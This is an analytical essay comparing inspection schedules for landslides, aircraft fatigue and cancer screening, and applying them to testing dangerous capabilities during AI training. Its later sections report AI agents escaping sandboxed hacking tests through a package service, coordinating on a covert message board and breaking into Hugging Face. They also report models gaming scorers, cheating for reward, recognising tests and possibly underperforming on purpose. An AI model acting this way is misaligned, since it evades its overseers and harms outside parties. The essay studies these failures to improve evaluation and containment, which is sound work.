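Accounting for soil moisture removed almost four-fifths of the false alarms on the perfectly known slope. Over the imperfectly known area, it removed about a quarter of the false alarms and halved the misses. In the actual record, both rules caught 70% of the landslides, but accounting for soil moisture reduced the share of harmless storms that raised an alarm from 28% to 17%. Despite this clear improvement, residents would still have received about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

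Each rule missed three landslides, and two of these were the same. Applying the published formulas to the published list shows that only the rain-only rule misses a slide in February 2019 that followed just 16 mm of rain on soaked ground, and only the moisture rule misses one in June 2014, when 146 mm fell on fairly dry soil. A system that raised an alarm whenever either rule called for one would have missed only two slides, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

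The simulation predicted the moisture rule's false alarms much better than its missed landslides. It predicted about eight false alarms a year, and the record shows seven or eight. It also suggested one missed landslide every 31 years, but there were three in about two decades. Roman Quintero and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the records. The location of one missed landslide is known only to within 100 square kilometres, more than the whole study area, and some slides happened over 10 kilometres from the rain gauge. They may be right, but the rule caught seven of only ten landslides, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

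A second comparison comes from a railway in Seattle that landslides often block. The existing rule compared three days of rain with the rain of the 15 days before. It already accounted for earlier conditions, but crudely, by counting rain instead of the water left in the soil. *Integrating real-time subsurface hydrologic monitoring with empirical rainfall thresholds* (Mirus, Becker and colleagues, 2018) replaced the 15-day rainfall with readings from sensors in the slope. The new rule missed fewer landslides and raised fewer false alarms.

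Mirus, Morphew and Smith (2018) improved the warning rule further in *Developing Hydro-Meteorological Thresholds for Shallow Landslide Initiation and Early Warning*. They compared versions of the rule by threat score, the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms, so a perfect rule scores 1.

| Version of the Seattle rule | Threat score |
|---|---|
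| Recent and older rainfall | 0.09 |
| Recent rainfall and measured soil wetness | 0.21 |
| The same measurements, with a better-shaped boundary for the alarm | 0.30 |
| Better time spans, plus an accurate forecast of the next day's rain | 0.44 |

Soil wetness alone accounts for only about a third of the total improvement. The rest came from better design, some of which might have helped a rain-only rule too. The final score also overstates the method's performance, because the team used the rain that actually fell instead of a forecast and chose the settings on the same 17 landslides used for scoring.

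The final version caught 71% of the landslide days and gave a false alarm on 2% of the other days. When the team chose settings that weighed misses and false alarms differently, the rule caught 94% of the landslide days but gave false alarms on 11% of the other days. These two versions of a dynamic rule performed so differently that the choice of what to optimise can matter about as much as the choice of model.

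### Where soil wetness adds little

Past rain helps a forecaster only if the slope's wetness varies. *Hillslopes in Humid-tropical Climates Aren’t Always Wet* tested how well both kinds of rule predicted when water pressure would build up in two soils, which makes widespread landslides more likely. On a coarse soil that was wet for only part of the year, the rule that included soil wetness had a threat score of 0.8, against 0.6 for rain alone. On a fine soil that was wet all year, knowing the soil was wet added almost no information, and both rules scored 0.2.

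Marino (2020) found that including soil moisture cut false alarms without adding misses, and that it helped most in soils with little room to store water. Bogaard and Greco describe a less favourable result from a river basin in northern Italy, where a rule that used the water stored in the basin identified landslides more accurately than the rain-only rule but gave somewhat more false alarms. Overall, the two rules performed about equally.

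Tracking the state also takes money and effort. Rain gauges have existed for centuries, while soil moisture sensors need maintenance, drift over time and can be damaged by animals or vandals. Mirus, Bogaard and colleagues warn that a sensor may not last until the next major landslide, because the rain that causes widespread slides may come only about once in ten years. Replacing one disturbs the soil, so the new readings may not match the old ones.

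Choosing where to measure is also hard. At a site in Sitka, Alaska, the team dug two pits less than 10 metres apart. In one, the soil stayed so wet that its moisture readings were of little use, but the groundwater rose and fell with the storms. In the other, groundwater appeared only during the heaviest rain, and its mere presence was the best sign of landslides in the region. No one could have predicted this difference by looking at the hillside. Detailed physical models have a similar problem. Guzzetti and colleagues noted in their 2007 review of European thresholds that calibrating such a model requires the time and place of past slope failures along with local rain measurements, and that these data are scarce and expensive.

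### Retiring aircraft parts at a fixed age

Metal can break under a load it has carried thousands of times before, because each repetition lengthens a small crack. Engineers call this fatigue. In an aircraft, the loads come from lift on the wings, landings and cabin pressurisation.

Under the static rule, called safe life, engineers retire a part at a fixed age. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines a safe-life structure as one that can withstand the repeated loads of its expected service life without detectable cracks. Suppose a test wing survives 40,000 simulated flights. The engineer divides by four, to allow for weaker wings and rougher flying, and retires every wing after 10,000 flights. If most wings are as good as the tested one, the airline wastes three-quarters of their useful life. Yet a wing with a serious manufacturing flaw might fail after a few hundred flights.

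Several accidents exposed these limits. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) covers the 1954 crashes of two De Havilland Comets, whose pressurised cabins broke up in flight, and the crashes of US Air Force B-47 bombers in 1958 and an F-111 in 1969. John Lincoln wrote in a 2000 paper on the Air Force's experience that the B-47 crashes led it to create its structural integrity programme and the F-111 crash led it to adopt damage tolerance. The F-111 lost a wing after only about 100 flight hours because of a manufacturing flaw, so no economically sensible retirement age would have prevented the crash.

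Another approach is a fail-safe structure, in which a second part can carry the load if the first one breaks. According to Lincoln, the Air Force learned from an F-4 crash at Nellis Air Force Base in January 1973 that this works only if inspectors find the broken part before the second one fails too. The second part only gives the operator more time to find the break.

### Assuming a crack and tracking its growth

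In damage tolerance analysis, engineers assume that the part already has a crack. They calculate how fast it will grow and schedule inspections to find it before the part fails. The standard growth law, Paris's law, is da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each metal. ΔK describes how strongly each cycle pulls at the tip of the crack. It is proportional to the stress and to the square root of the crack's length.

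If m is 2, squaring ΔK cancels the square root, so growth per flight is proportional to the crack's length and the crack grows exponentially. Suppose inspectors can find a crack of 1 mm, the part breaks when the crack reaches 32 mm, and the length doubles every 2,000 flights. Growing from 1 mm to 32 mm takes five doublings, or 10,000 flights. To guarantee two chances of finding the crack before the part breaks, the airline has to inspect every 5,000 flights.

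Inspectors need the second chance because they miss some cracks. If they find 80% of such cracks at each inspection and misses are independent, 4% get past both. But if the first inspection comes just before the crack reaches 1 mm, the next two come 5,000 and 10,000 flights later, when the crack is about 6 mm and 32 mm long. By the second of these, the part is about to break, so a careful airline would inspect more often.

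The resulting schedule looks fixed, with an inspection every 5,000 flights. Unlike in the safe-life approach, the interval is based on an estimate of crack growth and has to change when the estimate does. Fairly small changes can invalidate the schedule.

| What changes | Window | Inspections certain to fall in it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 flights | 2 |
| Stress is 20% higher | About 6,900 flights | 1 |
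| Inspectors cannot find cracks shorter than 4 mm | 6,000 flights | 1 |
| m is 3, with the same growth rate at 1 mm | About 4,750 flights | 0 |
| Neighbouring cracks join up and break the part at 4 mm | 4,000 flights | 0 |
| m is 4, with the same growth rate at 1 mm | About 2,800 flights | 0 |

For aircraft metals, m is often nearer 3 or 4 than 2, so the crack grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. An engineer who accurately measured the growth of a short crack but assumed a constant doubling time could set an inspection interval longer than the entire window.

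Higher stress has caused trouble in practice. Lincoln reports that the Air Force's training command dramatically changed how it flew its T-38 jets without telling the maintenance engineers, so the inspection intervals stayed the same. The growth law was still valid, but the engineers' inputs to it were out of date.

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost much of the top of its fuselage in flight, partly because cracks had joined up. TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018) attributes the accident to cracks at many points along riveted joints, in an aircraft that flew in warm, humid sea air. Boeing had advised the airline to inspect the joints, but the airline had not carried out the required inspection. The accident therefore exposed an organisational problem as well as a technical one, since a well-chosen inspection interval gives no protection if the inspection isn't done.

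Regulators responded by limiting the use of inspection, but they kept damage tolerance. According to the Federal Register (1998), a change to US rules aimed to ensure that widespread cracking at many sites would not occur during an aircraft's designed service life. Under the FAA's later guidance, manufacturers cannot rely on inspections alone for structures prone to such cracking. They can still use safe life where damage tolerance is impracticable, as with landing gear. Very strong steel can break from a short crack. If the critical length in the example were 2 mm, the window would be one doubling, and two chances of detection would require an inspection every 1,000 flights. Retiring the part early may then be cheaper and safer.

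These accidents and rule changes are good evidence of why engineers stopped relying on safe life alone. They are weaker evidence of how many crashes damage tolerance has prevented, because aircraft design, materials and inspection equipment also improved over the same decades.

### Cancer screening at fixed intervals

The usual static rule in cancer screening is to invite everyone in an age group for a test every T years. A tumour has a detectable period, which starts when the test could first find it and ends when it causes symptoms. Screening helps only if a test falls within that period, much as an inspection has to happen after a crack becomes detectable and before it becomes critical. Unlike with cracks, the length of the period varies greatly from one tumour to another.

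In a simple model, the test is perfect and detectable periods follow an exponential distribution with mean m years. A tumour is equally likely to become detectable at any time between two tests T years apart, so the wait u until the next test is uniformly distributed from 0 to T. The chance that the detectable period lasts at least that long is e^(−u/m). Averaging this over u gives the share of tumours that screening catches, (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)).

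| Time between tests | Caught when the mean period is 3 years | Caught when it is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92% | 63% |
| 1 year | 85% | 43% |
| 2 years | 73% | 25% |
| 3 years | 63% | 17% |

Screening every two years catches almost three-quarters of the slow tumours but only a quarter of the fast ones. Yearly screening doubles the cost and still misses more than half of the fast ones. Even screening every six months, which takes four times as many tests, catches a smaller share of fast tumours than screening every two years catches of slow ones.

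The tumours that screening misses appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear test and before the next one is due, usually because the patient has noticed symptoms. Some were present at the last test, but the test did not show them or its reader overlooked them. Others became detectable only afterwards and grew quickly. More frequent testing can help with both kinds, but a better test would do little for the second. Doctors therefore go back to the earlier images to work out which kind a cancer was.

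An imperfect test also reduces detection proportionally more for fast tumours than for slow ones. If each test finds only 80% of detectable tumours, independently of earlier results, testing every two years catches 65% of slow tumours instead of 73%, and 20% of fast ones instead of 25%. The next test often comes before a missed slow tumour causes symptoms, but rarely before a missed fast one does.

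This means that judging a screening programme by what it finds can be misleading. If half of all new tumours are slow and half are fast, about three-quarters of those found by the two-year schedule are slow, while about three-quarters of the interval cancers are fast. Patients whose cancers were found by screening would tend to live longer even if treatment made no difference, because their tumours were less aggressive to begin with. Statisticians call this length bias. A programme can therefore detect many cancers and still protect patients poorly against the most dangerous ones.

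### Screening according to risk

Risk-based schedules vary the interval between examinations from person to person. Some use facts that hardly change, such as inherited genes. Others use the result of the last examination, which brings them closer to a dynamic model. After a colonoscopy, for instance, a doctor may ask a patient with several large polyps to return much sooner than one whose bowel was clear.

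A made-up screening programme shows how much a better schedule could gain from the same number of tests. It covers 1,000 people at high risk, who develop 8 cancers a year between them, and 3,000 at low risk, who develop 6. Testing everyone every two years takes 2,000 tests a year, as does testing the high-risk group every year and the low-risk group every three years.

| Detectable periods | Cancers caught per year, everyone every 2 years | Cancers caught per year, schedule by risk |
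|---|---|---|
| Mean of 3 years in both groups | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Mean of 1 year in the high-risk group and 3 in the other | 7.8 | 8.8 |

The risk-based schedule helps very little if tumours grow equally fast in both groups, even though people in the high-risk group are four times as likely to develop cancer. It helps more if their tumours also grow faster. To choose a good interval, a doctor needs to know how quickly a tumour would develop as well as how likely one is to appear. The improvement also comes with a drop in the number of cancers caught each year in the low-risk group, from 4.4 to 3.8.

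More frequent testing also causes more false alarms. If each test gives 5% of healthy people a false alarm, and the errors are independent, 23% will have had at least one after five tests and 40% after ten. Some of the tumours that screening finds would never have caused harm, and earlier treatment helps with only some of the rest. The formula counts every detection as a success, so it can't show whether a schedule saves lives. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different schedules and compare advanced cancers, deaths and harm from unnecessary treatment.

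### When it is worth tracking the hidden state

A dynamic model needs a system with memory, in which the same load can be harmless at one time and dangerous at another. Metal fits this description well because fatigue cracks do not heal between flights. Soil fits it less well because it loses the water it gains from each storm. On the fine soil that stayed wet all year, the soil's history made almost no difference to how a forecaster should judge the next storm.

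Someone must also be able to measure the state, or something that changes with it. An engineer can measure a visible crack directly, but the sensors in Sitka gave different signals within 10 metres of each other, and a doctor can't measure a tumour until it is detectable. If the measurement is poor, a steep threshold turns small errors into wrong decisions, as the 69 mm shift near Naples shows.

A measurement shows the current state of a system, but setting the date of the next check also requires a growth law. Aircraft engineers are best placed to work one out because they can grow cracks in samples of the same metal in a laboratory. Even they need to know how pilots are flying the aircraft. Doctors may know the average growth rate of a type of cancer, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, come from patients whose tumours grow much faster than average.

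Finally, the user needs enough past failures to set the alarm and check that it works. Laboratory engineers can break as many samples as they can afford, but landslide forecasters have to wait for the weather to cause landslides. The study near Naples had 10 landslides and the one near Seattle had 17. A simulation can add thousands of storms, but it reproduces any mistake in the growth law, and the simulation for Naples underestimated missed landslides.

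If one of these four conditions is missing, it is safer to keep a fixed limit and use the estimated state only to bring a check forward, because an unnecessary early check wastes some effort but a wrongly postponed one can let a failure through. The moisture rule near Naples could cancel alarms as well as add them. Cancelling alarms when the soil was dry spared residents a net 92 false alarms, but it also removed the alarm for the landslide of June 2014.

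## Check which assumptions fail for AI training runs

AI training clearly meets one of the four conditions for tracking a hidden state, which is memory, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. The other three (a measurable state, a growth law and enough past failures) are doubtful. Models of cracks, slopes and tumours also assume, usually without needing to say so, that the object does not react to an inspection, that the level that counts as dangerous stays fixed, and that the inspection does no harm. All three assumptions can fail for an AI model.

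### A state that one number describes

Crack length and load give an engineer most of the information that matters about a part, but a test score gives much less information about a model. Suppose half of Harbour's 100 tasks involve finding flaws in software and half involve moving through a network after a break-in. A model that solves 20 of each kind scores 40. A model that finds 40 flaws but cannot move through a network gets the same score, though only the first model could carry out an attack from beginning to end.

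Some test tasks are also faulty. OpenAI uses a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a given software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any of its models. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, explains in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some tasks are impossible because no one can exploit the flaw as the task requires. If all 198 are impossible, even a perfect hacker would score only 78% and never reach a danger threshold of 80%. Cheating can instead inflate the score. OpenAI's agents worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could have submitted correct ones without breaking into the target.

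These problems are reasons to improve the test rather than stop measuring. Landslide forecasters gain from tracking soil wetness even though one number can't fully describe the soil. Harbour can keep a separate score for each skill that an attack needs, and check by hand the tasks that no model ever solves.

### A known law of growth

Paris's law lets an engineer calculate how long a crack will take to reach a critical length. Developers have no such law for hacking or any other dangerous skill, because Snell and colleagues' formula covers only the start of an improvement. Harbour therefore has to fit a curve to its own scores, and several curves fit equally well, as they would if its model scored 20 on day 15 and 35 on day 30.

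| Assumed growth | Forecast score on day 45 | Model reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of tasks each day | 50 | Day 55 |
| The same percentage each day | 61 | Day 44 |
| Ten-step tasks, with the same gain per step each day | 59 | Day 45 |

The forecasts differ by more than Harbour's ten-day response time. The test on day 45 would help show which curve was right, but for two of the three, the result would come too late.

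Even closely related behaviours can follow different curves within one run. OpenAI searched the records of a run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Agents contacted one another without permission at a roughly constant rate, but the rate of serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. These behaviours are habits rather than abilities, but they show how much growth can depend on what training happens to reward. In one task, for example, an agent earned a reward by breaking into the place that held the reference answer and copying the answer, which made similar behaviour more likely.

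Paris's law is only a curve that fits laboratory measurements, so a developer could in principle find a similar one by repeating a training run many times. Developers can afford this for small models but hardly for the largest. Short forecasts are safer. All three curves above reach the alert level of 40 on day 34 or 35, so Harbour could start its next test on day 35 without knowing which curve is right. Its safeguards would then be ready on day 45, about when the two faster curves reach 60. Harbour should make a new forecast when a new stage of training starts.

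### Enough past failures

AI developers have almost no record of severe failures, whereas engineers can collect failure data by breaking metal samples in a laboratory. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case in which a group of AI agents attacked someone without authorisation.

A record of training runs without a disaster is weak evidence that the next run will be safe. If a company has trained 20 models without a disaster, and every run carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as 14% per run at the 95% confidence level. New models are also more capable than those in the record, so their risk may well be higher.

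Lesser failures are much more common. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of recorded attempts from training and testing for cheating and other misbehaviour. Developers can also cause failures on purpose, as Anthropic did when it taught a model to cheat at programming. This resembles breaking metal in a laboratory, although no one knows how closely the artificial failure matches a natural one. OpenAI's search has a similar limit because the company tuned it to find the kinds of behaviour that had led to the attack. Harbour can use these failures to decide what to look for and to check that its alarm works on known cases, but not to state the probability that its schedule will catch the next danger.

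### An object that ignores inspection

Unlike a crack, an AI model may behave differently when inspected because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental RL run.

Some later figures are much higher. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' written reasoning in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Anthropic also reports significantly more such remarks from its Sonnet 5 model than from earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety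 tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the American level within a few months.

A model's written remarks are a poor measure of how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests and treats them as a lower bound on how often models recognised a test. Anthropic says that its Mythos 5 model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

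*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared models' remarks about being tested with their internal signals. The paper applied a simple detector to six models, using these signals to tell test questions from ordinary conversations. It also tested Olmo 3 at four stages of training. The signals for the two already differed after pretraining and became easier to separate after the first stage of post-training. In the 32-billion-weight model, the share of answers with at least a weak hint of awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Yet the detector and the remarks barely agreed on which questions the model had recognised as tests, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

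For its newer Claude models, Anthropic uses internal signals to judge whether evaluation awareness affected the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of test transcripts with such an effect: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether the effect makes Mythos 5.2 look better or worse, or by how much.

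The effect can go in either direction. OpenAI's six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they identified the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% when they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases and the real ones match only roughly.

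By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when a line in the instructions said the task was a test. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Harbour therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

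Most of this evidence is about how models choose to behave, but a danger threshold concerns what they can do. A model can't solve a hard hacking task merely by recognising a test, but it could fail an easy one on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers this possible, whether the model is instructed to fail or does so on its own. Suppose Harbour's model solves only half the tasks it could whenever it recognises a test. On day 30, it could solve 40 tasks and recognises a test 10% of the time, so it scores 38. On day 45, it recognises a test 60% of the time, so it scores 38 or 39 even though it could now solve 55 tasks, 15 more than on day 30.

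No one has shown a commercial model doing this to that extent in a hacking test, so a developer shouldn't assume that capability is growing whenever scores stay flat. But a schedule can require testers to report a measure of the model's awareness of being tested with each score, and to treat a low score as a lower bound on capability if that awareness has risen. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside tester that went further and declined to assess a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

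### A fixed danger level

The length at which a crack becomes critical depends on the metal and the load, and an engineer can recalculate it when either changes. Harbour's danger threshold of 60 depends on conditions that are harder to control, such as how many copies of the model someone runs. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack, someone who runs 20 independent copies has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, even though the model's score is the same.

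Copies that work together may be more dangerous still. METR found that OpenAI's agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Safeguards can reduce the danger. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This measures how often the models tried to attack, not how skilled they were, but it shows that the same weights can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another.

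A model that solves 60 of Harbour's tasks becomes less dangerous if hospitals repair the flaws those tasks represent. Harbour can't count on this, because it does not run the hospitals.

A moving limit is manageable if someone notices that it has moved. The Air Force's engineers missed such a change when T-38 pilots began to fly differently. Harbour should record the conditions behind its threshold of 60, including the number of copies, their tools, their token allowance and the state of outside defences. If any of these changes, Harbour has to reconsider the threshold, even though the weights are the same. For example, if cooperation between copies lowers the threshold to 50, a model that gains one task a day becomes dangerous on day 45 instead of day 55.

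### An inspection that does no harm

An X-ray exposes a patient to a little radiation, and a buried sensor disturbs the soil, but neither causes the failure the inspector is looking for. By contrast, a hacking test of an AI model led to a real break-in in July 2026.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent. It had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent (a copy of a model working on a task with tools) to work alone on an isolated computer, but the agents escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages.

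The trouble had begun during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

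The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the improvised message board or understand its significance. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on that message board. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks. They could already produce the correct flags, but they wrongly believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident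 and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this effort did not improve their scores.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and copied four private code collections. Some other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they connected it to the break-in and began to contain it, 12 days after the agents had returned to the internet and almost eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting.

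METR's account is independent but limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week of the attack. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system after studying this attack, so we can't tell from this how well it would catch a different one.

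Harbour's plan allows five days after an alarm to prepare safeguards, but a hacking test needs strong containment before it starts. That containment has to hold a model more capable than its last score suggests, since the test is meant to find out whether the model has improved. Testing more often also increases the risk of a break-in. If each test has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one break-in is about 4% over four tests and 11% over twelve.

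Testing less would not remove the danger, however. The agents had first reached the internet during training, so a company that skipped its hacking tests could still have a break-in and would know less about its model's abilities. The tests would be safer with a commercial product's safeguards in place, but they would no longer measure everything the model could do for someone who stole its weights.

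### Saving, copying and restoring a model

Harbour's checkpoints give it some advantages over engineers and doctors. Harbour can fine-tune a copy of its day 30 checkpoint for hacking and still have the original, whereas an engineer who breaks a wing to test it can't fly it afterwards. Several teams can also test identical copies at the same time.

Saved checkpoints let a developer re-examine a training run later with better methods. Heidari and colleagues could compare the stages of Olmo 3 after training ended because the Allen Institute had published the checkpoints. Records of a run are also useful for this. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and says experiments that remove parts of the data would help find the causes.

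Suppose Harbour's model scores 50 on day 45, and the company wants to know when the score passed 40. It can test the checkpoint halfway between day 30 and day 45, see whether the score had passed 40 by then, and keep halving the gap. If the ability only rises, four tests are enough to identify the day and nine the hour. But at five days per test, four tests in sequence would take 20 days, so this method is more useful for improving the next schedule than for responding to the alarm.

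Harbour can also go back to day 30 and continue from there, losing 15 days of training. A rollback does not recover a stolen copy or undo an attack, and the same training would probably produce the same ability again. Old copies also need guarding. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint that was still in use.

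Finally, unlike a forecaster, who can't stop the rain, a developer can stop a run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks after the attack. If Harbour paused training during each five-day test, its model could not gain ability while testers worked on the result. Pausing for the three tests before the end of the run would add 15 days to the 60-day schedule.

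### Advice from safety engineering

Safety engineers disagree with how AI developers have borrowed from older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI because its behaviour is so uncertain. They also doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness will work for large networks, since engineers have long found such proofs hard to apply to much simpler software.

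They would instead carry over the practice of managing risk throughout a system's life. They think aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions during development, not only because test flights ended without crashes. They criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on tests just before release. A developer should list the hazards before training, record what it does about each one, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. They also recommend the British principle that a developer should keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

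Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into rigid rules, because the argument has to change with the system. Fixed test dates are still useful as a minimum, and Harbour could revise its argument after each test. They support their proposals with reasoning and a worked illustration, but give no evidence that safety cases have prevented AI accidents. They acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to set their safety requirements.

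The table compares the six assumptions across the four fields, and adds the ability to save and restore the system.

| Assumption | Landslides | Metal fatigue | Cancer screening | AI training | Consequence for the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number describes the state | Partly, but wetness varies within metres | Yes, for a visible crack | Partly, once a tumour is detectable | No, there are many skills and only stand-in tasks | Score each skill separately |
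| Growth follows a known law | Partly | Yes, from laboratory tests | Only on average | No | Use short forecasts, and only to bring a test forward |
| There are many past failures | Few in any one area | Yes, in the laboratory | Yes | Almost none | Learn from near-misses, but claim no detection rate |
| The object ignores inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Report awareness with every score |
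| The danger level is fixed | No, it varies between slopes | Yes, if metal and load stay the same | No, it varies between patients | No, it depends on tools, copies and defences | State the conditions and review the level when they change |
| Inspection does no harm | Almost | Almost | No, it can lead to needless treatment | No, a test can lead to a real attack | Have containment ready before the test |
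| The system can return to an earlier state | No | No | No | Yes, from a checkpoint | Save and guard checkpoints, and retest them with better methods |

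## Choose what starts an evaluation

Harbour starts a test every 15 days, even if its training has just sped up or entered a new stage. It could instead test when compute has grown by a set multiple, when a stage of training ends, when a quick check shows a gain, or when the model receives new tools. These triggers respond to different causes of capability growth, so a developer that relies on only one will miss gains that another would have caught.

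### What each trigger catches and misses

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiple | Test when compute has grown fourfold | Growth from more training, even if the run speeds up | New tools and, if only raw compute counts, better methods and data |
| Calendar time | Test every 15 days, or every six months after release | Slow growth from any source | A burst shorter than the interval |
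| Stage of development | Test after midtraining and after RL | Changes of pace that the developer has planned | Growth in the middle of a long stage |
| Score on a cheap test | Test when a quick benchmark rises by five tasks | Unexpected gains in the skill it measures | Other skills, and abilities that ordinary prompts do not show |
| Change in tools or access | Test before the model gets a web browser or a new group of users | New abilities with the same weights | Growth during training, and tools that customers build themselves |

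Compute is a practical trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before the run starts, can count it along the way, and can show the logs to an outsider. A model that recognises a test could lower its own score, but it can't change the amount of compute used to train it. The weakness of this trigger is that the danger depends on what the model can do, and compute only measures what the developer put into it.

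Effective compute narrows this gap. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, each operation counts double. But for gains that hardly affect loss, the estimate depends on which other measure of progress someone chooses. In OLMo 2, for example, the last fifth of pretraining multiplied compute by 1.25 and added 1.6 points to the how-to score. If the score had kept rising by 1.6 points each time compute grew by that factor, matching the 11.9 points from midtraining would have taken about five times as much pretraining, and matching the 5.1 points from post-training would have taken another doubling. The score might not have kept rising at that rate, and a different benchmark would give different multiples. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed 4x.

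### Three gaps in a compute rule

Suppose Harbour's next run lasts 120 days at constant throughput, so raw compute grows by the same amount each day. If Harbour counts multiples from early in the run and the last test falls on the final day, the tests spread out as follows.

| Rule | Last tests of the run | Share of the run between the last two |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Days 15, 30, 60 and 120 | Half |
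| 4x | Days 7.5, 30 and 120 | Three quarters |
| 6x | Days 3.3, 20 and 120 | Five sixths |

A rule with multiple k leaves a share of 1 − 1/k of the run between its last two tests. This spacing makes sense because loss falls smoothly with each multiplication of compute, so the 90 days after day 30 may bring no more progress than the 22 days before it. But scores on Harbour's ten-step tasks can rise steeply. If the model's success rate per step is 0.70 on day 7.5, 0.80 on day 30 and 0.90 on day 120, it would score about 3, then 11, then 35. The last interval would add 24 tasks, more than Harbour's safety buffer.

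The starting point of the count also matters. If the first test falls on day 10, the second falls on day 40. The third would fall on day 160, after the run has ended. Harbour could instead count from its previous model. If the new model overtakes the old one's effective compute on day 12, it reaches 4x that amount on day 48 but would not reach 16x until day 192. Either way, the rule leaves at least the last 72 days of the run without a test, so Harbour needs a separate requirement to test at the end.

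Rules based on raw compute can also miss changes during RL. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 10, raw compute rises to only 1.1 times its earlier level, which would not trigger a test under a 4x rule. Even a 2x rule would trigger one only if RL used as much compute as all of pretraining. Yet Anthropic's experimental model learned how to cheat during RL, and several other behaviours changed at once in that stage.

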